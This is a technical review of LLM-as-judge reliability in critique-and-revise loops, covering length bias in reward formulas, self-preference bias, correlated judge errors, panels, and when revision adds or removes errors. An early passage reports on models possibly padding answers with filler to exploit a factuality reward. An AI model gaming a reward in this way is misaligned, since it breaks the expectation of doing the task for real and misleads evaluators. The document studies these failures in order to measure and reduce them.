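$$r = \frac{S}{1 + T} + \lambda_{\text{len}} \log(1 + S) + \lambda_{\text{llm}} \cdot \text{judge}$$

$T$ is the number of claims in the answer, and $S$ is the number that the evidence supports. The second term rewards detail, and the third is a judge's rating of relevance. The released settings turn the second term off, but the first term still favours longer answers. It is $4/6 \approx 0.67$ for an answer with 4 supported claims out of 5, and $16/21 \approx 0.76$ for one with 16 out of 20. Both answers have 80% of their claims supported, but the longer one has four unsupported claims instead of one.

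Like factual precision, the first term credits true statements that don't answer the request. Amatya and colleagues call these filler claims and found them in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. The relevance rating had too little influence to offset this credit, so the reward rose with the number of filler claims.

The reward formula is clearly flawed, but there is only weak evidence that the model learned to exploit it by padding its answers. Among the methods that wrote long answers, 36% to 46% of biographies contained filler, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. It also made slightly fewer claims per biography than the untrained model. On a second set of questions, removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision by 15 points, compared with 13 for the untrained model.

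Two other methods changed length more visibly. On the second set of questions, KnowRL raised the average number of claims from 29.4 to 33.1, but less than one of the additional claims was supported. FAITH, which was trained on short answers, cut its biographies from 27.6 claims to 0.6. It had the highest precision on that test, although its answers contained almost no information.

A builder who scores drafts by their supported claims should therefore count only claims that answer the request. However, when two of the researchers audited 300 claims, they found that 99% of the claims the automatic relevance check kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant. The replication doesn't show that the original systems failed, because the team trained each model only once and with smaller budgets than the original papers.

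### Change the judge's priorities or retrain it

An instruction to ignore length is easy to add, but it may not work. A builder can test it by padding verified passages with true, irrelevant sentences and checking that every original claim still gets the same verdict.

A more direct method is to ask the judge about each quality separately and have a program combine the answers. Cao and colleagues did this with 87 qualities, including verbosity and factual accuracy, and learned the weights from labelled examples. Average agreement with the labels across 21 judges rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. A builder can see the weight on verbosity and set it to zero, although related qualities such as detail may still carry some of the effect. The method doesn't make the judge better at recognising false statements. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer was more factually accurate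 only 64% of the time, where chance would be about 50%.

Training the judge on misleading examples reduces bias much further. Zhou and colleagues wrote wrong answers that were longer, more confident or better formatted, and trained judges to reject them. The table compares this with ordinary training. Its flip rate covers all the biases they tested, and JudgeBench is the test with objectively correct choices.

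| Judge and training | Flip rate | Accuracy on original pairs | Accuracy on biased pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B judge, ordinary | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge, bias-aware | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B reward model, bias-aware | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 56.6% |

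Both flip rates fell sharply, but agreement on JudgeBench also fell by about four points. That loss may be avoidable, because when the team added the same examples to the ordinary training of a Qwen reward model, its flip rate fell from 33.3% to 14.4% and its JudgeBench result rose by two points.

The retrained models also did better on the biased pairs than on the original ones, which is strange because a judge that ignored length and formatting should do about equally well on both. In the training examples, the added length and formatting always belonged to the wrong answer, so the models may have learned to treat them as signs of a bad answer. If so, a retrained judge could reject a correct explanation of TCP because it is detailed. A builder can check for this by including test pairs in which the longer draft is more accurate.

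Other forms of training reward a judge for giving the same verdict in both orders as well as the right one.

Removing the effects of order and length still leaves other surface preferences. Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *BIASSCOPE*, used a language model to search for them in seven small judges. One was a preference for answers that match the source word for word, even when another answer is equally correct. This resembles the way some factuality metrics underrate paraphrases. Rewriting wrong answers to appeal to the preferences the model found raised the judges' error rate by an average of 6.9 points.

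## Check whether the judge favours its own writing

Unlike bias from order or length, self-preference depends on who wrote the draft. It matters in a critique loop because builders often use the same model, or two models from the same company, to write and judge the text.

Suppose a judge compares its own description of TCP with another model's, and the two give different limits for the unscaled window. It might prefer its own draft for any of these reasons:

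| Reason | The judge's own draft | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Earned preference | Correctly gives 65,535 bytes | The judge picks the better draft |
| Favouritism | Wrongly gives 32,767 bytes | The judge picks its own draft but would have flagged the same number in another model's |
| Shared error | Wrongly gives 32,767 bytes | The judge learned the wrong number in training and passes it in any draft |

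It does no harm for a judge to prefer its own writing when that writing is better, but favouritism and shared errors can both leave a false number in the text. Unrelated models can also share an error if both learned the same wrong number, so a judge from another company may show no favouritism and still miss the error.

### Split the bias into its parts

A simple count of how often a judge picks its own answer penalises judges that write good answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, start instead from comparisons where an answer key or another trusted source shows which answer is better. They define bias as how often the judge votes for itself minus how often it deserves to, and split it into two terms:

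$$\text{Bias} = (1 - \text{Acc}) \cdot \text{ILSP} - \text{Acc} \cdot (1 - \text{LSP})$$

Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better. LSP (legitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer in those cases. ILSP (illegitimate self-preference) is the average probability that it does so when the other answer is better.

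Take a judge with an Acc of 0.8, an ILSP of 0.5 and an LSP of 0.95:

$$0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.10 - 0.04 = 0.06$$

Out of 100 comparisons, this judge picks its own answer 86 times, although that answer is better only 80 times. It wrongly picks its own answer 10 times and wrongly rejects it 4 times, so the two kinds of mistake partly cancel. If LSP fell to 0.875, the judge would wrongly reject its own answer 10 times as well, and the bias would be exactly zero even though it still picked its own worse answer 10 times. A builder who wants fewer false statements should look at the first term, which measures how often the judge wrongly picks its own answer, as well as the total.

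### Compare with another model's mistake

An ILSP of 0.5 doesn't prove favouritism, because a judge that couldn't tell the answers apart and guessed would have the same figure. Roytburg and colleagues check for this by finding another model that also answered the question badly. They put that model's answer in place of the judge's own and ask the judge again:

$$\Delta s = s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)$$

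Here $x$ is the question, $o_J$ is the judge's own bad answer, $o_K$ is the other model's bad answer, and $o_R$ is the better answer that each is compared with. $s_J$ is the probability that the judge votes for the bad answer. Only $\Delta s$, the extra probability when the bad answer is the judge's own, counts as favouritism.

The team applied this check to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 16 models and nine datasets. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, because the judges were almost as likely to vote for another model's bad answer as for their own. About half of the earlier results stayed statistically significant, and in 44% of the experiments the bias was zero or negative. GPT-4, for example, was less likely to vote for its own inferior news summaries than for other models'.

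In one of the results that survived, Llama 4 Scout judged answers to reading-comprehension questions with known answers. It voted for its own wrong answers 35.3% of the time, 6.5 percentage points more often than for other models' wrong answers. An impartial judge of the same ability would still have voted for a wrong answer about 29% of the time, so poor judgment caused far more of these errors than favouritism did.

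Two bad answers can be bad in different ways, so the comparison isn't perfect. But the results were similar when the team used only answers that made the same mistake as the judge's own answer. Most of the models are from 2024 or earlier, and on the open-ended tasks the team used other language models to determine which answer was better.

### Strong judges and their own mistakes

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is one of the four studies that Roytburg's team reproduced. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models on mathematics, factual multiple-choice questions and code. Judges that were better at the task preferred their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. Most of this preference was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own mathematics answer and only one of the two answers was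 right, its own was right 97% of the time.

The harm was concentrated in questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly. When Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and its opponent was right, it chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on the factual questions. Among these models, stronger judges made fewer mistakes but were generally more likely to choose their own wrong answers over correct ones, although this pattern was weak for code.

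That seems to conflict with Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), who found less self-preference in larger models in *Beyond the Surface*. They measured bias as the judge's vote share for its own answers minus the share those answers got from a panel of three other models. The bias was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 points for the 14B version. But this measures total bias, which can be small even when ILSP is high. For example, a judge with an Acc of 0.95, an ILSP of 0.86 and an LSP of 0.97 has a total bias of about 0.01.

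In experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict showed less harmful preference for their own writing, and models trained to reason at length showed even less. The relative improvement was smaller on factual questions than on mathematics and code, probably because a judge can redo a calculation but can't work out a fact it never learned.

Roytburg's team told ordinary models to reason step by step, then compared their votes on their own bad answers with their votes on other models' bad answers. The effect of reasoning on favouritism was inconsistent, and some Qwen models showed more of it. Both results could be right, because reasoning can help a judge reject bad answers in general while it still favours its own.

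### How much current models favour themselves

The most detailed figures for current models come from medicine. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search service. Each model then scored and ranked all eight answers to each question, without names and in random order. The main measure compares the ranks that different judges give to the same answer:

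$$D = (\text{average rank from the other seven judges}) - (\text{rank from the author})$$

If the other judges rank an answer 4.2 on average and its author ranks it 3, then $D$ is 1.2. Averaged over all the questions and judges, $D$ was 1.22 places, out of a possible seven. All eight judges favoured themselves, but by very different amounts:

| Judge | Places higher than outside judges ranked it | Score compared with outside judges (0–5 scale) | Competitors ranked below its own answer |
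|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always ranked itself above its competitors, but the panel also ranked its answers first by a wide margin. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did but still ranked them near the top, which suggests that it may score all answers strictly. In a critique loop that scores one draft at a time, a judge's score for its own text is therefore uninformative until the builder knows how that judge scores other authors.

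Physicians haven't finished checking the answers, so there is no independent record of when a model was right to rank its own answer higher. The measure also can't distinguish favouritism from agreement. A judge that ranked answers only by whether they matched what it had learned would still rank its own answer highly, because that answer came from the same training.

Some judges favour their own answers, while others disfavour them. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as nearly equal in quality. They counted a judge as picking its own answer only if it did so in both orders. They then subtracted a baseline, which was how often the same judge picked a given answer when neither was its own. Eight models favoured themselves, nine disfavoured themselves and three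 were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19%, against 42%. The requests were general, such as how to clean a showerhead.

### Run the test on your own judge

Results differ so much between models that a builder needs to test the judge in question. One way is to collect false claims that the judge's own model has written and put the same claims into drafts by another model. The judge then checks both sets without being told who wrote them. The percentages here are invented:

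| False claims passed in its own drafts | False claims passed in other drafts | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 15% | Favouritism |
| 40% | 38% | Missing knowledge or a shared error |
| 15% | 40% | Bias against its own text, or extra suspicion of familiar errors |

As with any planted error, the surrounding text should be consistent with the false claim in both sets. The test also needs true claims from both authors, because a judge that favours its own writing may wrongly flag more true claims in other authors' text. As a rough guide to sample size, Ansari and colleagues calculated that about 119 pairs would be enough to detect a small-to-medium difference in scores.

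### Possible causes

One explanation is that judges recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that models that were better at recognising their own text also preferred it more strongly. That is only a correlation, and the medical study gives some evidence against explicit recognition as the main cause. When Ansari's team put the model names next to the answers, the average preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the same 200 questions. If explicit recognition caused the preference, the names should have strengthened it, unless the judges had already recognised their own answers without them.

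Familiar wording may be another cause of self-preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri found in 2024 that judges rated text with low perplexity more highly than people did. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict, and a model's own text usually has low perplexity for it. *Beyond the Surface* supports this explanation with an experiment in which another model rewrote both answers in the same "attractive" style. The self-preference of the base Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Some bias remained, so wording is probably not the only cause.

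A label that names the author can also change the verdict. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this without any model-written text. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, then rated all the sets on a seven-point scale. Without labels, seven of the ten gave their own sets higher average scores. This preference disappeared once the team accounted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, and left out two judges that gave nearly everything the same score.

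The team then showed judges the same sets with the label "your own selection" or "another language model". All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, by an average of 0.43 points, whether or not the label was true. In a follow-up with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points out of ten but lowered the scores for feasibility. Neither task had a factually correct answer, so the size of the effect on a fact check is unknown.

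The two labelling results look inconsistent, since model names slightly weakened self-preference while the label "your own" strengthened it. The difference may arise because a judge doesn't recognise a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own, but neither study tested this.

Shared training data could explain why a judge favours related models. In the medical study, judges ranked the answers from their own company's two models an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other companies did. That average includes each judge's own answer, so it can't show how much of the preference extends to the company's other model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026), a study of panels whose judges never score their own output, cites earlier findings that judges favour models from their own family even with a rubric. *Beyond the Surface* also found that training two different models on the same data reduced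 the self-preference of both. This would be a poor remedy for fact checking, because models trained on the same data are likely to learn the same false facts.

### Hide the author, reword the draft or change the judge

Hiding the author's name is easy, but the medical study suggests that it does little to reduce self-preference. It is more important to avoid phrases like "check your previous answer", which work like the "own" label. A loop in which one model writes and judges over several rounds often includes such phrases by default. The builder can instead present the draft as a text by an unnamed author.

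Rewording both drafts in one style can help when a judge has to choose between them. It is risky for technical text, because the rewriting model may drop a phrase like "at least" or correct an error that is still in the original. The judge should therefore check the facts in the original wording. Rewording also does not address shared errors such as 32,767, because a change of style leaves the wrong number in place.

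Asking the judge to choose the better answer on each criterion may also reduce favouritism. Yang and colleagues had strongly biased judges do this for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority of the five choices. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5%. They compared it with judges that scored each answer alone, so part of the reduction may come from switching to pairwise judging. A rubric by itself didn't help in the medical study, where the preference was 1.22 places with one and 1.26 without, on a smaller sample.

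Using a judge from another model family is the most direct remedy for favouritism. The switch is worth making if the new judge is about as accurate as the old one, but a much weaker judge could easily miss more errors than the switch prevents. In the Llama 4 Scout example, removing all favouritism would have prevented fewer than one in five of the model's votes for its own wrong answers.

### Judges from different companies repeat the same errors

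Switching to a judge from another company does much less to reduce shared errors. Hossain and colleagues found that ten open-model judges provided only as much information as three or four independent ones. They also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench. On average, these judges picked the better answer 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

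Across a larger set of six leading models, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's own models. Between a leading model and a small open one, it was only 0.07.

These correlations make it possible to estimate what a second judge adds. If two judges miss shares $m_1$ and $m_2$ of the false claims, and their misses have correlation $\rho$, the share that both miss is

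$$m_1 m_2 + \rho \sqrt{m_1(1 - m_1)\, m_2(1 - m_2)}$$

Suppose the first judge misses 10% of false claims and a reviser looks at any claim that either judge flags:

| Second judge | Missed by the second judge | Correlation | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good and fully independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |
| Equally good, from another company | 10% | 0.56 | 6.0% |
| Much weaker open model | 30% | 0.07 | 4.0% |

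The weaker model adds more here than a second strong one, but it would probably also raise more false alarms. The correlations come from judges choosing between answers, so they may differ for individual false claims. A builder can measure them on the planted-error test by counting the errors both judges miss.

Judges of different designs can also make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, studied Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On 84 of Jev's most confident errors, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent. More expensive models from the same three companies did so 94.8% of the time.

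For a second model of this type, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5%, compared with an expected 47.9%. Decider's training code uses GPT-5.6 Sol to label synthetic examples, which is one possible source of shared errors.

Some of these "errors" may not be factual mistakes. The 84 items came from ratings of essays, dialogues and chatbot answers on ordered scales, and people often disagreed about them. Jev made 72 confident errors on items that several people had rated, and 62 of those errors were on items where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed unwritten conventions that the judges weren't given. The result is good evidence that judges depart from human ratings in the same way, but weaker evidence that they accept the same false claims.

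### What a panel can add

A panel combines the verdicts of several judges, usually by majority vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another, a task close to checking a claim against a source passage. On the main dataset, the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and the first five provided 90% of that.

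| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

All nine judges agreed on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items and were right on 90.9% of them. Unanimous verdicts from independent judges with the same average accuracy would have been right almost every time. Each correct label was the majority choice of 100 people, who often disagreed, so some of the judges' errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence.

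The comparison with the best single judge is a little unfair to panels, because Kohli could identify that judge only by using the correct labels. An earlier study found that panels beat single judges, but Kohli points out that it compared them with the average judge. A panel is a reasonable precaution for a builder who can't tell which judge is best. A builder with a good test set can find the best judge, and using it alone is usually cheaper. Rao and Callison-Burch also found no panel that reliably beat the most accurate single judge.

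Adding weaker models to a panel makes it more independent but can make its majority vote worse. In experiments by Hossain and colleagues, a majority vote of the three leading models scored 93.3% on RewardBench, while a mixed panel of eleven judges scored 91.5%. On a safety dataset where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

Averaging scores has the same limit as voting. In a simple model, judge $i$ gives a score of $Q + C + e_i$, where $Q$ is the true quality, $C$ is an error that all the judges share, and $e_i$ is the judge's own random error. The average over $n$ judges is

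$$\bar{J} = Q + C + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

Adding more judges shrinks the last term but leaves $C$ unchanged. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to estimate $C$ from the pattern of scores and remove it, which reduced errors by up to 26.8% across 12 benchmarks. For continuous scores, the method normally assumes that quality is the strongest factor the judges' scores share. If nearly every judge has learned the same outdated fact, the method could treat that agreement as quality. A small set of human-checked answers can help prevent this error.

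Other voting rules have helped less. Kohli tried established methods of weighting judges by reliability. Even with access to the correct labels, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Hossain's team built a program that used 100 human-labelled examples to choose between voting methods, and it chose an ordinary majority vote on all eight factuality datasets.

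## Decide whether a critique should lead to a revision

A model that revises a draft in response to a critique may correct the errors the critique identifies, but it may also introduce errors into sentences that were correct. Most sentences in a decent draft are correct, so a revision can add more errors than it removes even if it fixes a large share of the incorrect sentences and spoils only a small share of the correct ones.

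### Fixes and breakages

Suppose a share $p$ of the claims in a draft is right. Revision fixes a share $f$ of the wrong claims and breaks a share $b$ of the right ones. The share of right claims then changes by

$$\Delta = (1 - p)f - pb$$

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls $f$ the "recovery rate" and $b$ the "harm rate", and *Correction and Corruption* (2026) bases its analysis on the same two rates.

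Kumar and colleagues provide an extreme example. They took 300 solutions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had written to school arithmetic problems from a test called GSM8K, of which 265 were right. They then told the model to revise each solution, without any critique. It fixed 11 of the 35 wrong solutions and broke 69 of the right ones. (The paper gives the 265 and the 69, and its other figures imply the 300 and the 11.) So $f$ was 0.31, $b$ was 0.26, and the change was

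$$\frac{35}{300} \times 0.31 - \frac{265}{300} \times 0.26 \approx -0.19$$

The model repaired wrong solutions at a slightly higher rate than it spoiled right ones, and it still lost 19 points, because there were so many more right ones to spoil. To break even, $f$ has to be $p/(1-p)$ times as large as $b$:

| Share right before revision | How many times larger than $b$ the rate $f$ must be |
|---|---|
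| 40% (the five-claim TCP draft) | 0.67 |
| 88% (the GSM8K solutions) | 7.6 |
| 95% | 19 |
| 99% | 99 |

If 95% of a draft's claims are true, a reviser that makes more than about 5% of those claims false leaves the draft worse, even if it fixes every error. The TCP draft is unusually bad, so almost any revision would help it. A draft from a strong current model is probably much nearer the bottom of the table.

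The formula was designed for answers that are either right or wrong. It fits prose less well, because a reviser can also delete claims or add new ones. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends that evaluations of revision report both how many claims gained support and how much of the original's supported content survived. A builder can do this by counting deletions separately from breakages.

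### One round of revision with different feedback

The same team ran the most informative test of a single revision. A model wrote a response, received one of several kinds of feedback, and then revised the response. The tasks came from GSM8K; IFEval, whose instructions contain requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit; and HaluEval QA, a set of factual questions with supporting passages. The IFEval part covered 1,664 requirements in 1,080 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. Only Llama did the GSM8K and HaluEval QA tasks. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

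| Feedback | IFEval requirements met | HaluEval answers right | GSM8K solutions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Critique by a judge without the task or source | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Critique by a judge with the task or source | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| The same, but naming only the failed requirements | 85% | – | – |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| A program's perfect report of what was wrong | 90% | 81% | 91% |

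A program checked whether the revised IFEval responses met the requirements, and an answer key determined whether the revised GSM8K answers were correct, so no language model judged either. On HaluEval, a program looked for the known answer in the response, and a small entailment model decided the cases where the wording differed. This strengthens the experiment because a second judge might share the first one's mistakes and count them as improvements.

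On IFEval, feedback from the judge that was not given the task left the responses 17 points worse than an instruction to revise with no feedback. The model fixed nearly as many requirements with this feedback (90) as without it (98), but it broke 331 requirements that it had already met, compared with 56 without the feedback. In the formula, $f$ was about 0.35 in both cases, while $b$ was 0.24 with the feedback and 0.04 without it.

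This judge had unusually little information, since it was given only the response and had to infer the user's request. Kumar's team therefore ran a follow-up on 300 responses in which the judge also saw the request, but with the checkable requirements removed, as if they were in a separate system prompt. Its critiques still lowered the pass rate by 8 points, and two repeat runs gave almost the same result. A judge given a document's topic but not the house rules for writing it is missing similar information.

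The HaluEval result is closer to ordinary fact checking because the judge saw the question and lacked only the source. Revising after the critique lost 3.7 points, but revising after a bare instruction to revise lost 3.0, so the critique itself may have done no extra harm. The 1.3-point gain with the source was also within the noise.

### The precision of the critique

A missed error leaves the draft as it was, while a false complaint invites the reviser to change something true. Let $\pi$ be the precision of the critique. Suppose the reviser corrects a share $g$ of the false claims that the critique names and spoils a share $h$ of the true claims that it names by mistake. If the reviser leaves the rest of the text alone, revision helps only when

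$$\pi g > (1 - \pi)h$$

In the test of 100 claims, the judge caught 15 of the 20 planted errors and wrongly flagged 16 true claims. With $g = 0.8$ and $h = 0.1$, a revision would fix 12 claims and break one or two. If the 20 errors were spread over 1,000 claims, the judge would, at the same rates, still catch 15 errors but wrongly flag 196 true claims. The revision would then fix 12 claims and break about 20. A revision loop can therefore improve every text in a test set full of errors but damage the much cleaner drafts it was built for.

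The IFEval counts suggest that this formula is too optimistic. Of the 331 requirements that the model broke after the uninformed critique, the judge had wrongly reported 185 as already broken. It had not mentioned the other 146, which the model broke while editing something else. More accurate critiques would have prevented the 185 failures, but preventing the other 146 requires smaller edits.

Across the kinds of feedback in the table, the number of requirements fixed ranged only from 90 to 128, while the number broken ranged from 13, with the perfect report, to 331. Precision is therefore the natural explanation for the differences, although Kumar and colleagues noticed the pattern only after their original prediction had failed. They then predicted the same pattern for the other two datasets and found it, but they had only three kinds of feedback to rank, and one was perfect by design.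 On those datasets, the perfect report could not break a right answer because it triggered a revision only when the answer was wrong.

The form of the feedback also affects how much a revision helps. On 300 IFEval responses, a bare score from 1 to 5 raised the pass rate by 3.6 points, compared with 5.9 for both the plain instruction to revise and a written critique, and 7.4 for the perfect report. The weak result for scores is a good reason not to send a draft back merely because a reward model gave it a low correctness score.

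Telling the reviser to act only on the most serious complaint reduced the loss from 10.1 points to 3.8 for the judge without the task, but did not eliminate it. Asking the judge whether the response met every requirement, instead of whether it was good, cut its false alarms on satisfied requirements from 55% to 41%, but the final result was no better. Reducing false alarms may not lead to a measurable improvement when so many remain.

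### The same loop with another judge

Giving the Gemini judge the problem statement did not make it useful on GSM8K. The model fixed 23 solutions after its critiques and broke 29, because only about a fifth of the complaints were right. When Kumar's team replaced Gemini with Claude Haiku 4.5, the picture changed:

| Change after one revision, in points | IFEval | HaluEval QA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
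| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without the task or source | −14.5 | −3.7 | −3.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, without the task or source | −9.2 | −7.3 | −3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the task or source | +3.8 | +1.3 | −2.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, with the task or source | +7.1 | +15.7 | +5.7 |

Every Haiku result kept its sign in two further runs. Haiku's informed critiques even outperformed the perfect report on the last two datasets. This is possible because the report included only the fact that the answer was wrong, while Haiku's critiques could also give the reason.

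Both judges did harm when uninformed, but the benefit from an informed judge depended on which one it was. Earlier in the study, when the judges only decided whether documents supported claims, the choice of judge made little difference. It evidently matters more when another model acts on the judge's complaints, so a judge's accuracy on isolated claims doesn't show that its critiques will improve a draft.

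The plain instruction raised IFEval scores by 3 points but lowered GSM8K scores by 19. Kumar and colleagues suggest that this is because a model can reread a task's instructions and check its response against them, but has nothing further to consult once it has finished a calculation. That is plausible, although a model could in principle work the problem again. The plain instruction may also have implied that something was wrong, which would lead a small model to change answers it had no other reason to doubt.

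If their explanation is right, a factual claim from memory is more like the finished calculation. A model that learned the wrong size for TCP's window field has no better information on its second attempt. If it is given RFC 9293, it can look up the field and base its revision on the text.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

In intrinsic self-correction, a model criticises and revises its own work with no new information. Self-Refine made this popular. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, published by Huang, Chen and colleagues in October 2023, found that without outside feedback another attempt could preserve errors or introduce new ones. The paper became the standard reference for scepticism about intrinsic self-correction. The underlying puzzle is why a model would give an answer it knows is wrong.

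Self-correction can help because checking is sometimes easier than writing. A model may notice a contradiction or a missing step when it rereads a text. Newer results are also more favourable than the title of Huang's paper suggests. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) found that, averaged over its models, self-corrected answers were significantly better than first answers on every benchmark. The gains were modest for Gemini Pro on two hard tests, perhaps because a strong model has already corrected itself while reasoning. The study also warns that an unusually high revision rate can indicate a bad prompt, since the model may be replacing acceptable answers instead of improving poor ones.

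*RefineBench* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It tested models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields and used a checklist to grade each answer. Most models gained little from refining their own work over several turns, but improved significantly when they received feedback. Reasoning models also struggled, tending to keep working on aspects they had already addressed, so they didn't fix the problems they had overlooked.

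*FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025) probably has the most relevant experiment on self-feedback for technical text. Models answered questions about two companies' quarterly reports in about 50 words, and often had to calculate the figures. In the self-refinement version, the model ran its own calculation code, read the results together with the reports, criticised its answer and revised it. GPT-4o, which was also given an expert's answer, then scored accuracy, numerical correctness and support from the reports, for a total between 3 and 15. On a sample of 50, its scores agreed well with those of finance-trained raters.

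| Model and feedback | Score out of 15 | F1 for the numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, no revision | 9.8 | 27.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, own feedback | 9.2 | 25.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, feedback from Fino1-8B | 10.0 | 30.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no revision | 7.5 | 19.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, own feedback | 6.7 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, feedback from Llama-3.3-70B | 8.0 | 22.9 |

F1 here compares the numbers in the answer with those in the expert's answer. Both small models scored lower after using their own feedback. For the six larger models in the study, including GPT-4o, self-feedback raised or lowered the score by at most 0.2 points. The reports were available throughout, so access to a source was not enough to make self-criticism useful. Feedback from another model helped, but by less than a point. Fino1-8B is no larger than the model it advised and has the same architecture, but it has extra training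 on financial data. This suggests that knowledge of the subject can matter more than size.

A model can also try to check its draft more independently by using Chain-of-Verification, in which it turns the draft into questions and answers them separately, so that the draft's wording has less influence on the answers. For the TCP draft, one question would be "What is the largest value of the window field?", with no mention of 32,767. This can help only if the model learned the right number but wrote the wrong one in the draft.

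### Feedback from tests and tools

Programmers can get better critiques by running the code. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*, Zhang and Kothari (2026) gave four models 32 programming problems that models had often failed. After each failed attempt, the model received the compiler's message or a failing test with its expected and actual outputs. They counted an error as fixed if the next version passed more tests.

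| Type of error | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Code does not compile | none occurred | 15 of 17 fixed (88%) |
| Program crashes | 24 of 29 (83%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |
| Wrong output | 192 of 572 (34%) | 215 of 612 (35%) |
| Program too slow | 22 of 118 (19%) | 24 of 112 (21%) |

A compiler message usually identifies a line and a fault, while a wrong output shows only that there is a mistake somewhere. Repair rates are mostly higher when the feedback is more specific, but the Java crashes don't fit this pattern. Ten of those 17 crashes came from one model, GPT-4.1-mini, which fixed none of them.

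The reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, fixed 56% of their wrong outputs, compared with 27% for the other two models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1-mini. The feedback was equally reliable for all four, so a lot of the difference comes from the reviser's own ability.

These figures only describe $f$. The loop revised only code that had failed a test, so it never had a correct program to break. A revised program that passes more tests may still fail others, and the revision could also have introduced a fault that the tests didn't cover. The design is still worth copying for prose. If a reliable check comes first and only the claims that fail it are revised, $b$ stays low even if the reviser is unskilled.

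CRITIC (Gou, Shao et al., 2023) applies the same idea more widely by basing a model's critiques on the results of outside tools. It is a precedent for checking a draft with lookups and calculations before revising it, as the ReAct judge did with the TCP draft. However, a search result is usually less decisive than a failed test.

### Revisers that can't follow a correct complaint

A model may fail to fix a text even when the critique is flawless. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, ruled out bad feedback as a cause of failure by using programs that reported every remaining fault. The tasks had exact rules about length and wording, such as writing a given number of words while keeping certain phrases. With up to eight revisions, the average success rate ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%.

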